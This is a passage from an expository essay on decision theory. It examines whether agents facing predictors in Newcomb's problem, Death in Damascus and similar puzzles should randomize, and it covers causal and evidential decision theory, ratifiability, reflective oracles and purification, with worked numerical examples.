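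If the player lets an unpredictable fair coin choose a box, she averages $50 whatever the predictor expected, because the boxes always contain $100 between them. That is $10 more than she would get from the envelope. The problem, as Solomon quotes it, has no rule about randomizing. The envelope would be her best choice only if she had no unpredictable coin, or if the predictor put less than $80 in the boxes when it foresaw that she would use one.

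Solomon's defense of CDT doesn't use a coin. It explains the appeal of the envelope as ordinary caution, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, the agent starts with its worst result and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied not by the probability p of getting at least that much but by a smaller number, such as p². Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance that it expected each box. Box A then gives her at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its value to her is

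$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25.

A cautious player takes the envelope because it is worth $40 and carries no risk. Someone who thinks such caution is irrational can instead dismiss the intuition in favor of taking the envelope as a familiar mistake. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater poses no new difficulty for CDT.

The reply is neat, but it makes the choice depend on how confident the agent is that the predictor expected her to take the envelope. If she is sure enough of this, she thinks there is $50 in each box, and even a cautious follower of CDT will take a box. Solomon lets the agent's beliefs and inclinations adjust to each other. With a 90% accurate predictor, she ends up indifferent between all three options and about 85% likely to take the envelope. If she actually took the envelope about 85% of the time, and the predictor remained 90% accurate about each act, she would average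 about $35, compared with $40 if she always took the envelope.

Caution is also a reason to avoid the coin. If the predictor has put all the money in one box, a coin toss gives a cautious player an even chance of $100 or nothing, which she values at $100 × 0.5² = $25, so she would rather have the envelope. The coin's $10 advantage therefore applies to someone who cares only about her average winnings, like the player in this report.

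Caution doesn't help CDT with Death either. As Solomon acknowledges, all three of the traveler's options can end in her death, and they are equally risky once she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. As she sees it, choosing a city herself gives her a chance of dying that is either 0 or 1, though she doesn't know which, while the coin makes it one half. Solomon thinks she could reasonably be indifferent between choosing and flipping the coin. But that is plausible only if she ignores everything she knows about Death's record, because Death has arranged for the unknown chance to be 1 whenever she chooses for herself.

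### A seller who profits from being right

The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's adversarial offer, who charges $1 for a box and puts $3 in each one she expects the buyer not to take, is also a frustrating predictor. The buyer may take one box or neither, and both of them believe that the seller's predictions are 75% accurate. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds $3 only a quarter of the time, and loses an average of 25 cents:

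0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Without a coin, EDT recommends buying nothing, while CDT recommends buying a box. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller predicted the first box with probability a, the second with probability b, and no purchase with probability n. The first box then contains money with probability b + n and the second with probability a + n. These add up to 1 + n, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, which is more than its $1 price. Once the buyer has paid, she can see that she has probably chosen the empty box.

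An unpredictable fair coin turns the offer around. If the seller predicted that the buyer would take a particular box, the $3 is in the other one, and the coin finds it half the time. The buyer makes an average profit of

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

If the seller predicted no purchase, both boxes are full and the profit is $2. So the seller loses at least 50 cents on average to anyone with such a coin, when she had hoped to make 25. The coin doesn't have to be fair. A buyer who chooses each box more than a third of the time still profits on average, even if the seller learns the odds and puts the money in the less likely box.

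To stay in business, the seller must be able to foresee how coins will land, or else punish their use. If she can foresee the result, she breaks even when she is right two times in three. If she can't, she can leave both boxes empty for any buyer she expects to toss a coin. Suppose that she spots such buyers with probability d. Their average profit is then

(1 − d) × $1.50 − $1,

which falls to zero when d is one third. She has to spot half of them to make her usual 25 cents. Even breaking even takes far better detection than in Newcomb's problem, where spotting one coin user in 2,000 was enough because the penalty was so much larger than the gain.

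Punishing randomization can also lose the seller a sale, because a buyer who follows CDT and suspects that the seller expects her to randomize may conclude that both boxes are empty and walk away. The original offer works because the buyer knows that at least one box contains money. The seller avoids this problem if she removes the money only after seeing the buyer toss a coin.

Against a buyer who doesn't randomize, the seller can profit with any prediction accuracy above one half, because she can adjust the prize to suit her accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, while the seller expects to pay out 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 for every dollar she takes in. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61%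 more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

The seller can even make a certain profit from a buyer who expects to be predictable. In a longer version of the story, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT foresees that she will buy a box and lose an average of 25 cents, so she pays to cancel. This guarantees her a loss of 20 cents, though she could have kept her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the buyer expected to use an unpredictable coin on Tuesday, she would want the sale to go ahead and refuse to cancel it.

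Spencer gives a similar sequel to the Frustrater, in which the agent can either take $35 in one room or go into another and face the Frustrater. A follower of CDT expects to pick a nearly worthless box in the second room, so she takes the $35, even though the second room contains an envelope with $40. An unpredictable coin would solve this problem too, because she could then expect $50 in the second room.

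### Judging each option by its worst case

One of the repairs to CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention comes close to von Neumann's reasoning. The buyer may have no good grounds for a single probability that a box is full, so she could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If she values each option by the set that is worst for it, each box looks like a bad buy and she declines. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

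The same rule favors an unpredictable coin in all three frustrating problems. In Dicing with Death, the worst case for each city is that Death is there, while the coin is worth $499 wherever he is. The worst case for each of the Frustrater's boxes is that it is empty, but a coin toss between them is worth $50 however the money is divided. In the adversarial offer, a coin toss is worth at least 50 cents, unless the buyer thinks the seller may punish her for tossing. Then the worst result of a toss is losing her dollar, so under this rule she should keep it.

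The difficulty comes after the toss. Suppose the coin picks the first box in the adversarial offer. The buyer must still decide whether to pay for it, and in the worst case it is probably empty, so under the rule she should not buy it. Against the Frustrater, the same rule means she should ignore the coin and take the envelope. She gets the coin's 50 cents, or its extra $10, only if she follows the coin without judging the options again.

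## Can an agent use its own indifference to become unpredictable?

Someone who judges options by their worst case may want to toss a coin but then refuse to act on the result. An agent that values two acts equally loses nothing by letting a coin choose and has no reason to overrule it, so it can make itself unpredictable. But it also has no preference between different odds, so it may choose odds that a predictor can exploit.

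### A mixed choice is the average of its parts

Suppose a player thinks act A is worth U(A) and act B is worth U(B), given her beliefs about the prediction. She does A with probability p and B otherwise. If those beliefs stay fixed and the draw is independent of the prediction, her mixed choice is worth

p U(A) + (1 − p) U(B).

If A is at least as good as B, we can rewrite this as

U(A) − (1 − p)[U(A) − U(B)].

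The amount subtracted is never negative, so the mixed choice is never better than A. It is as good as A only if A and B tie, or if p = 1, in which case she isn't really randomizing. The same reasoning applies to any number of acts.

The averaging argument needs both assumptions. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) points out that a device which picked A exactly when A was better would do better than either act, but it would have to track facts that the player can't. The player's beliefs also have to stay fixed. In earlier sections, Newcomb players could gain by randomizing because their odds affected how the predictor filled the box. A CDT follower who is already looking at the boxes ignores that effect, so the argument applies to her.

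In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent has no tie between the acts that she could break at random. According to CDT, two-boxing is always worth K more than one-boxing, so deciding by a fair coin costs her K/2, or $500. According to EDT, one-boxing is far better against a 90% accurate predictor, and the acts tie only if the accuracy is exactly 50.05%.

A frustrating predictor does produce a tie. In Death in Damascus, suppose a traveler values her life at $1,000. Each city is then worth $1,000 to her times the probability that Death is in the other one, so the two cities tie when she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either.

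### How deliberation arrives at the tie

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation to show how a CDT follower might reach this point. The traveler starts with some probability of going to Aleppo, compares the value of the two cities, and shifts her probability towards the better one at a speed proportional to the difference. Since Death is a good predictor, each shift also changes her belief about where he is. If his predictions are 99% accurate, she passes through states like these.

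| Her probability of going to Aleppo | Probability that Death is there | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.696 | $696 | $304 |
| 0.6 | 0.598 | $598 | $402 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500 | $500 |
| 0.4 | 0.402 | $402 | $598 |

She lowers her probability when it is above one half and raises it when it is below. Her incentive to adjust weakens as she approaches one half, so she settles there if she adjusts gradually. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a more frantic CDT follower, who wants to leave as soon as he expects to stay, as though Death could predict everything except his latest change of mind. An agent who switches completely each time, rather than gradually, never settles.

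In Newcomb's problem, the same process raises the player's probability of taking both boxes until it reaches 1, because taking both is better by K whatever she believes.

Khan concentrates on a version in which survival is worth 10 and going to Aleppo costs 1. If s is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10s and going is worth 9 − 10s, so they tie at s = 0.45. With a 99% accurate Death, the traveler holds that belief when her own probability of going is 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from these figures.)

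The paper mainly discusses a similar model for followers of EDT, by the philosopher Simon Huttegger. In this model, as the traveler learns which beliefs and desires are behind her choice, she stops treating the choice as evidence about Death's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, this process leads even an EDT follower to take both boxes. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, the most natural form of the process makes the traveler certain to stay, so she is entirely predictable. If travel is free, she has no reason to become more or less inclined to go, so she keeps whatever inclination she started with.

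### Which odds should she use?

When the CDT follower reaches the tie, she values every mixture of the two cities equally. Zollman imagines an agent with a drawer full of coins, each with a different known bias. Tossing a coin doesn't break the tie, because she must first choose among infinitely many equally good coins instead of two equally good cities. People usually want a fair coin, but she has no reason to prefer it to one that lands heads nine times in ten. If Death learns the odds and waits in the likelier city, she has a 50% chance of surviving with the fair coin and a 10% chance with the biased one.

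The difficulty is even clearer in Newcomb's problem when the transparent box is empty (K = 0). A CDT agent is then indifferent between taking one box and taking two, and therefore between all probabilities p of taking one. A mirroring predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, so an agent who happens to settle on p = 0.9 averages $900,000 and one who settles on p = 0.1 averages $100,000, but CDT gives neither a reason to change.

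An agent also has to break its ties somehow, and a predictor can learn how. A program that always takes the first of several equally good options will stay in Damascus every time if Damascus comes first on its list. A traveler who breaks the tie by staying 70% of the time survives only 30% of the time once Death knows this. If she knows it too, she should think that Death is probably in Damascus, and then she is no longer indifferent. So she can remain indifferent only while she believes she is equally likely to choose either city.

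Even the odds at which deliberation settles may be the wrong ones. In Khan's version, the traveler settles on a 0.449 chance of going to Aleppo. If Death learns this and cares only about finding her, he waits in Damascus, and her average payoff is 4.04. A fair coin would give her 4.5. Her own indifference depends on where she thinks Death is, but to hide from him she needs odds that make him indifferent between the cities.

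Caution is one reason to choose the right odds. In a game of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, flipping a fair coin guarantees a player the best average payoff she can secure against an opponent who works out her odds. Zollman reports that the poker player Annie Duke used this reasoning against Erik Seidel, who adapted to each change in her play faster than she could adapt to his. Duke switched to a strategy that limited the advantage Seidel could gain, and won. But an agent that only maximizes expected value gives no extra weight to safety, so it still has no reason to prefer the fair coin.

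In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) get the right odds another way. They imagine artificial agents that follow CDT and can consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than one half. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program uses the oracle to answer this question about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers yes half the time.

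Each agent asks the oracle which of its two acts has the higher expected value and follows its answer. When the acts tie, the oracle answers at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent's probabilities are a best response to the others'. In matching pennies, both agents must therefore play heads half the time.

A reflective oracle gives an indifferent agent the right odds, though the agent has no reason to prefer them. The oracle supplies these odds because any others would make some of its answers false. When a game has several equilibria, different oracles lead to different ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which also uses reflective oracles, notes that it isn't clear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

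### Could an agent strictly prefer the coin?

An agent that preferred tossing the coin to either act would have a reason to use particular odds. Zollman surveys ways this preference could arise and finds problems with most of them.

One way to do this is to follow the worst-case rule from the last section. In Zollman's example, a traveler chooses between a short trip, on which she misses her connection if the first flight is late, and a longer but safer one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if its first flight is on time and 0 if it is late, while the long trip is worth 0.2 if that flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late.

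| Choice | 20% chance of delay | 70% chance of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The coin has the best worst case. But if it lands on the short trip, she holds an option worth 0.30 and wishes she had booked the long one. She would rather have a friend toss the coin and not tell her the result. The same can happen to someone who is unsure how to weigh two values, such as career and family, and judges each option by the weighting that is worst for it.

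A person's attitude to risk can also make her prefer tossing a coin to choosing directly. In Lara Buchak's theory, a person who likes risk may treat a probability p as if it were √p. Zollman considers two gambles that depend on the same event. The first loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins 2, while the second wins 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. This person values them at about 1.4 and 1.8, but values a roughly even mixture of the two at 2.4. Once she learns which gamble she has drawn, she wishes she could toss the coin again. A parent who tosses a coin to decide fairly between a daughter's softball game and a son's concert might wish the same, because one child still loses out.

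A forgetful agent has a better case for randomizing. Zollman retells the story of a driver who has to turn off after the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home quickly is worth 3, turning too early 0, and missing both turnings 1. She gets 0 if she always turns and 1 if she never does. If she turns at each barn with probability 1/4, she averages 9/8, because randomizing gives her a chance of getting home quickly. But this plan is hard to stick to. When she sees a barn, she calculates that it is the second with probability 3/7, so turning at once is worth 9/7 and looks better than keeping to the plan.

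The remaining cases depend on other people. A judgmental host thinks a guest greedy if she takes the larger cookie and falsely modest if she takes the smaller one, but approves if she tosses a coin. A guest who could fool him would pretend to toss it and take the larger cookie. Similarly, in Death in Damascus, the traveler benefits from Death's uncertainty about her destination, not from her own. Firmly deciding on Aleppo would work just as well if he couldn't foresee it.

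An agent that is indifferent between its options and tosses a free coin to choose avoids the regret that arises in most of these cases. The option it ends up with is worth exactly as much to it as the toss was, provided that learning the result doesn't change its beliefs about the prediction.

### Looking random without a coin

If the predictor is the only one who has to be uncertain, the agent may not need a coin. Zollman describes a simplified poker game by the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. One player has a face-up card showing a number between 0 and 1, and the other has a hidden card drawn at random from the same range. Each player puts in $1. The player with the hidden card may bet $2 or check, and her opponent may call the bet or fold. If the visible card is 0.6, she should bet with every winning card and bluff with a third of her losing ones.

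She could toss a biased coin to decide whether to bluff whenever she has a losing card. Or she could bet with any card below 0.2 or above 0.6 and check with anything in between. Her opponent can't tell a bluff from a real bet in either case, but with the second method the deal is the only source of chance, and she always knows what she will do once she has seen her card.

The economist John Harsanyi's purification argument extends this idea to private tastes. In Zollman's version, two people play matching pennies, but each has a slight private liking or dislike for playing heads. Suppose they play for $1, and each one's extra value for heads is a random amount between minus one cent and plus two cents. Each knows this range but not the other's actual amount.

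In equilibrium, each player plays heads if their private bonus is above about half a cent and tails if it is below. Neither player tosses a coin or is indifferent. But the threshold is near the middle of the range, so each thinks the other is almost equally likely to play heads or tails. As the private amounts shrink towards zero, the probabilities approach one half. If one player's threshold were much lower, that player would play heads too often, the opponent would respond, and the first player would want to change.

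Purification thus explains how players who always have a definite preference can seem to randomize at the right odds. It gives little protection against a predictor that can examine the player, because her private half-cent determines what she will do. A fair coin tossed after the prediction still protects her against such a predictor.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young show that private tastes can also prevent people from learning to predict each other. In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day for snacks and drinks, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose that, based on the play so far, one player thinks the other will play heads with probability 0.127. She is indifferent between her own two acts only if her tastes satisfy one exact equation, and the probability that they do is zero.

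Both players therefore almost always choose without randomizing. But they can't both predict well, because one wants to match and the other wants to differ. If each knew what the other was about to do, one of them would change her choice. Foster and Young prove that in games like this, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, however they learn and even if both plan far ahead.

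Exact ties are so rare here because the players predict from a limited record of past play, which is unlikely to produce the right number. In Khan's model, by contrast, the traveler's beliefs keep adjusting until they reach the tie. Foster and Young's result also wouldn't save that traveler from Death. Their players reveal something every day by acting on their predictions, so opponents can respond, whereas Death reveals his prediction only when he arrives. He may also have studied far more than her past choices.

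### When causal reasoning becomes a coin

Neal argues that an agent following CDT may randomize without deciding to. The argument uses Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the player must bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

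| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, the fourth plan beats the first by $50 and the second beats the third by $50. This leaves a CDT follower with the two plans that bet against the predictor. If she thinks the predictor probably expected one-boxing, she should take both boxes; otherwise, she should take one. But the predictor is more than 75% accurate, so when she leans towards either plan, she has reason to switch to the other.

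Neal imagines a display that shows an agent's current choice, "1" or "2", which she can change by pressing a button. After several hours a bell rings to show that ten minutes remain, and when they run out the displayed choice becomes final. She can't see a countdown, so she doesn't know to within a few seconds when that will happen. She presses the button whenever the other choice looks better. She soon realizes that she is switching back and forth. Her final choice will depend on exactly when the time runs out, so her deliberation works like a coin toss even though she was given no coin.

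It also tends towards particular odds. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, p her probability of ending up with one box, and q her probability that the predictor expected this. If she trusts the predictor's accuracy whichever act she ends up doing, then

q = (2R − 1)p + (1 − R).

The plans tie when q is one half, which makes p one half as well. If the transparent box contains b dollars, with b less than 50, the odds become

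p = ½ × (R − ½ − b/200) / (R − ½).

With an 80% accurate predictor, $1 in the transparent box lowers p only from 0.5 to about 0.49, while $20 lowers it to one third. So a small advantage for one act doesn't make her choose it every time. Whenever she has spent too long on one choice, her beliefs change and the other looks better. An agent that reasons once and stops at a tie has no such process to correct its odds.

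The problem is hard to set up because the bets assume a predictor that is right more than 75% of the time. If the predictor can't foresee when she will press the button, its prediction is independent of her final choice, and with q at one half it will be right only half the time. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the player could make Newcomb insurance possible, because thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair might affect when she presses the button.

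This conclusion depends on her ignoring how she will bet later. If she trusts the predictor's accuracy, she will want to bet that it was right, whatever she planned before. Ahmed considers a player who foresees this and compares only the two plans that end in that bet. Leaning towards either one-boxing or two-boxing makes that option look better to her, so she settles firmly on one of them. Neal doubts that a thoughtful person would let her first inclination settle the matter. Even so, CDT leads to mental randomizing only if she expects to carry out her whole plan.

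When the predictor does simulate her accurately, Neal finds that she doesn't need to randomize. She can't tell whether she is the simulation, and if she takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, she can expect nearly $125. CDT lets her settle on that plan, and EDT recommends it.

Neal's argument remains a problem for authors who rule out coins by stipulation. Spencer and Wells, as Neal quotes them, assume that the player who faces the Frustrater can't randomize or that it would be unwise for her to try. They can stipulate that she has no coin, but her indecision is harder to rule out if it results from the way she reasons. Neal suggests that the same difficulty might affect Oesterheld and Conitzer's adversarial offer, but does not work this out.

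### What does a near-tie cost?

Outside such special cases, exact ties are uncommon, but a player loses little by randomizing between nearly equal acts. If she estimates that the acts differ in value by δ and does the worse one with probability w, she expects to lose wδ, which is δ/2 with a fair coin.

Suppose the traveler thinks Death is in Damascus with probability 0.501. Going to Aleppo is then worth $501 to her, going to Damascus $499, and following the coin $500. Under CDT, she should refuse even a free coin, because following it would cost her $1 in expectation. But if Death can foresee everything except the coin, refusing it reduces her chance of survival from one half to almost zero, a loss of nearly $500.

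She could instead adopt a rule of tossing a fair coin whenever her two best options are within $2 of each other. This costs at most $1 per decision on average, and pays for itself if about one such decision in 500 involves a predictor like Death. The rule wouldn't affect her choice in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the two acts differ by $1,000 under CDT.

The rule also has to specify the odds, because if any odds were allowed, she would fall back into habits that a predictor can learn. Someone who knew about the rule could also exploit it by repeatedly offering her a choice between $100 and $98, costing her an average of $1 each time. She can avoid this by tossing the coin only when somebody might profit from predicting her.

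## Is there always a mixed choice the agent can stand by?

An agent who tosses a coin between nearly equal options still has to choose the odds. One test is whether she would be content with those odds after choosing them. A traveler who decides to stay in Damascus fails this test, because her decision is a sign that Death is waiting there, and she then wishes she had chosen Aleppo. If she decides to toss a fair coin instead, she has no such regret. Whether there are always odds that pass the test depends mostly on how the predictor reacts to small changes in them.

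### Choices that survive being made

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to the agent once she supposes that she has made it. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, made this precise for followers of CDT. Write U(B; A) for the value that CDT gives option B when the agent has the beliefs she would have on learning that she had chosen A. Then A is ratifiable if

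U(A; A) ≥ U(B; A) for every option B.

If she supposes that she has chosen A, she may change her belief about where Death is. She then keeps that belief fixed when she compares A with B, because CDT treats Death's location as beyond her influence.

Suppose the traveler values her life at $1,000 and Death goes to each city with the same probability as she does. If she settles on Damascus, she expects Death there, so staying is worth nothing to her and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000. If she settles on Aleppo, these values are reversed, so she can't stand by either choice. If she settles on going to Aleppo with probability p, staying is worth $1,000 × p and going is worth $1,000 × (1 − p). She would rather stay for certain if p is above one half, and go for certain if it is below. Only p = 1/2 is ratifiable, since both cities are then worth $500.

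The even mix is ratifiable because nothing beats it, although every other mixture of the two cities ties with it. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds this strange because if the even mix is rational, so is any other lottery between the same acts. But, as the last section showed, the agent stays indifferent only while she is settled on the even mix. Ratifiability therefore gives an indifferent agent a reason to use particular odds, which expected value alone does not.

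In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by K whatever p the agent chooses, so the only ratifiable choice is p = 0, which means two-boxing for certain. Even a mixed choice that does better than certain one-boxing against a threshold predictor, such as p = 0.51, is not ratifiable.

### The comparison with zero-sum games

Harper treats the meeting with Death as a zero-sum game, for which the even mix is the standard solution. Many such games have no equilibrium unless the players may randomize, and game theorists don't consider this an objection to looking for equilibria. Harper argues that the need for mixed choices isn't an objection to ratifiability either. On Harper's view, the agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected value under CDT. If she has no ratifiable option, Harper considers the case "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to yield no recommendation.

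Allowing mixed choices can greatly improve the advice. In a game Harper takes from Brian Skyrms, a player picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money as follows.

| Predictor expects | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

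The only ratifiable firm choice is shell 1, which pays ten cents. Now suppose the player picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and the predictor's expectations match those odds. Each of those two shells is then worth $73.33 to her, so this mixed choice is ratifiable too.

The player could still do better than these odds by committing in advance to pick shell 2 about 48% of the time and shell 3 otherwise, which would average $82.59. But with that mix, shell 2 is worth about $109 and shell 3 only about $59, so the player would want to take shell 2 for certain.

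Harper gives a similar answer to a problem by Reed Richter. Two partners each choose an act, and each expects the other to make the same choice. They get 10 each if both choose the first act, −1,000 each if both choose the second, and 100 each if they differ. Richter thought the first act obviously sensible and objected that CDT can't stand by it. Harper replies that each partner should choose the first act with probability 0.9244, which is ratifiable and earns them an average of 16.8 each. This assumes that they randomize independently. If their random draws always matched, they would never collect the 100, and the same probabilities would earn them an average of about −66 each.

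### A decision without regrets

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends the rule, named after the singer Édith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. CDT seems to violate this rule in a case invented by Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He values a world without them at 10 and his own death at −100, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath himself, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he thinks that 90% of the people who would press are psychopaths and that none of those who wouldn't are. Once he decides to press, the value of pressing falls to −89. If he decides not to, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, so the value of pressing rises to 10.

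Arntzenius's solution is for Johnny to adjust his inclination gradually, as Skyrms's deliberating agents do, until he has no reason to adjust it further. With these numbers, he ends up about 10% likely to press. His chance of being a psychopath is then 1/11, and pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. (Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, because of slips in the arithmetic.)

Arntzenius takes the 10% to be Johnny's confidence, at the end of his deliberation, that he will press, rather than the setting of a chance device. People seldom have a suitable device, and someone who did would face a different problem, with a separate option for each setting. Arntzenius admits that this view is "odd, to say the least", because it specifies what Johnny should believe about his act but not which act is rational.

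*Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games* (Wallace 2010) also examines Egan's cases, using games in which agents predict one another. It too defends a causal theory with mixed choices.

### A bet on two brothers

Benjamin Plommer thinks these defenses miscalculate the value of a mixed choice. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), he explains the mistake with a bet about pets. You are adopting two brothers, Tom and Tim, and the shelter has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send two cats or two dogs. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species. You must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog.

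A bet on either species would be fair by itself, and you are equally likely to get either one. You are certain to lose, but your friend averages the two bets and concludes that the arrangement is fair. The averaging fails because the fact that selects your bet also shows whether it will win.

Plommer finds the same mistake in a game show. The host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes, A and B, he expects the contestant to leave closed, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens A. Suppose she opens A with probability 11/20, and the money is therefore in A with probability 9/20. Each box is worth $55 to her:

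A: 9/20 × $100 + $10 = $55

B: 11/20 × $100 = $55.

If the host knows only her odds and places the money without knowing her draw, the mixed choice is also worth $55, and it is ratifiable. But if he foresees the draw, she will never find the $100, so the mixed choice is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50, and she would rather open either box for certain. No other mixed choice is ratifiable, and neither is opening either box for certain, so she has no option she can stand by.

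In general, if M is the mixed choice of doing A with probability p and B otherwise, the averaging rule gives it the value

p U(A; M) + (1 − p) U(B; M).

When the predictor foresees the draw, the correct value is

p U(A; A) + (1 − p) U(B; B),

because each act comes about only when the predictor has prepared for it. Johnny's case works the same way if pressing the button is a sign of psychopathy even when he presses it as the result of a mixed choice. The mixed choice that Arntzenius values at 0 is then worth about −9, and Johnny would do better simply not to press.

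Plommer's arithmetic is right. How the coin will land is another fact the agent can't influence, and if it is linked to where the money is, the coin is rigged against her. The averaging argument in the last section assumed there was no such link.

The objection doesn't affect Harper's argument, because Harper assumes that Death can't foresee the draw, and Plommer accepts that ratifiable odds exist in that case. Plommer thinks Death must foresee the draw, since otherwise the traveler could cheat him half the time and the story would lose its point. But Ahmed's version depends on a coin toss that Death can't foresee, so the story evidently still has a point without that foresight. Wallace, in a passage that Plommer quotes, recommends choosing at random against a very good predictor but is less sure about doing so against a Death capable of "actual prophecy".

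Arntzenius can answer that a mixed decision is a state of belief, which doesn't need to have the highest value of any option. Plommer agrees about what the agent should believe, but prefers James Joyce's reason for it. An agent who is confident that she follows CDT can't consistently expect to do something that CDT ranks lower, so her beliefs must settle at a point where CDT ranks the two acts equally. On Joyce's view, she may then do either. But it can be hard to carry out the act, and Plommer leaves this problem unsolved. If Johnny sees his hand moving towards the button, he will think it more likely that he is a psychopath and want to stop.

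### Why a ratifiable choice usually exists

If the predictor can't foresee the draw, the agent can nearly always find a choice to stand by. Bell and colleagues consider environments in which the result of an act depends on both the act and the agent's odds. They prove that a ratifiable choice always exists if the results vary continuously with the odds, as they do when the predictor can only take a fixed number of samples.

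The proof is short when there are two acts. Let p be the probability of the first act, and let D(p) be the expected value of the first act minus that of the second, for an agent who has settled on p.

- If D(1) is zero or more, an agent who is certain to do the first act has no reason to switch, so p = 1 is ratifiable.
- If D(0) is zero or less, p = 0 is ratifiable for the same reason.
- Otherwise D(0) is positive and D(1) is negative. An unbroken curve that starts above zero and ends below it must cross zero somewhere. At that p the two acts tie, so p is ratifiable.

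Newcomb's problem falls under the second case, because D(p) is −K for every p. In Death in Damascus, when Death copies the traveler's odds, D(p) falls from $1,000 to −$1,000 as p rises from 0 to 1, and it crosses zero at p = 1/2.

With more than two acts, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. For any mixed choice, we can hold the predictor's response to it fixed and list all the choices that would then be best. Any mixture of best choices is also best, so the list has no gaps. Given continuity, Kakutani's theorem implies that at least one mixed choice appears on its own list and is therefore ratifiable. Arntzenius uses a similar theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a deliberating agent always has some state of belief that further deliberation would not change.

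The theorem doesn't guarantee a good choice. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent and an opponent who picks with the same probabilities get 2 each if both pick *a*, 1 each if both pick *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always picking *a*, always picking *b*, and picking *a* one time in three are all ratifiable, with average payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

### When the predictor's response jumps

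A threshold predictor violates the continuity condition. If Death waits in the likelier city, his location changes abruptly when p passes one half, so whether any mix is ratifiable depends on his rule for ties. If he tosses a coin, the even mix is ratifiable. If he always stays in Damascus, a traveler with even odds would rather go to Aleppo, and no odds are ratifiable. Plommer's game show requires an even more exact rule. When the host knows only the odds and bets against the likelier box, a mix is ratifiable only if he responds to odds of exactly 11/20 by putting the money in A nine times in twenty.

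An online post, *When wishful thinking works*, suggests getting around such jumps by adding a small random error that the agent can't foresee. If the traveler's odds vary slightly around one half, Death will be in each city about half the time, whatever Death does in an exact tie. The traveler can then come as close as she likes to a choice she can stand by.

A clause that penalizes randomizing can cause a worse problem. In the adversarial offer, each box costs $1 and may hold $3. Suppose the seller reliably predicts the buyer's plan and leaves both boxes empty if the plan involves chance.

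| Buyer settles on | What the seller has done | What the buyer would now prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the first box | $3 in the second box only | Buying the second |
| Buying the second box | $3 in the first box only | Buying the first |
| Buying nothing | $3 in both boxes | Buying either |
| Any mixed choice | Both boxes empty | Buying nothing |

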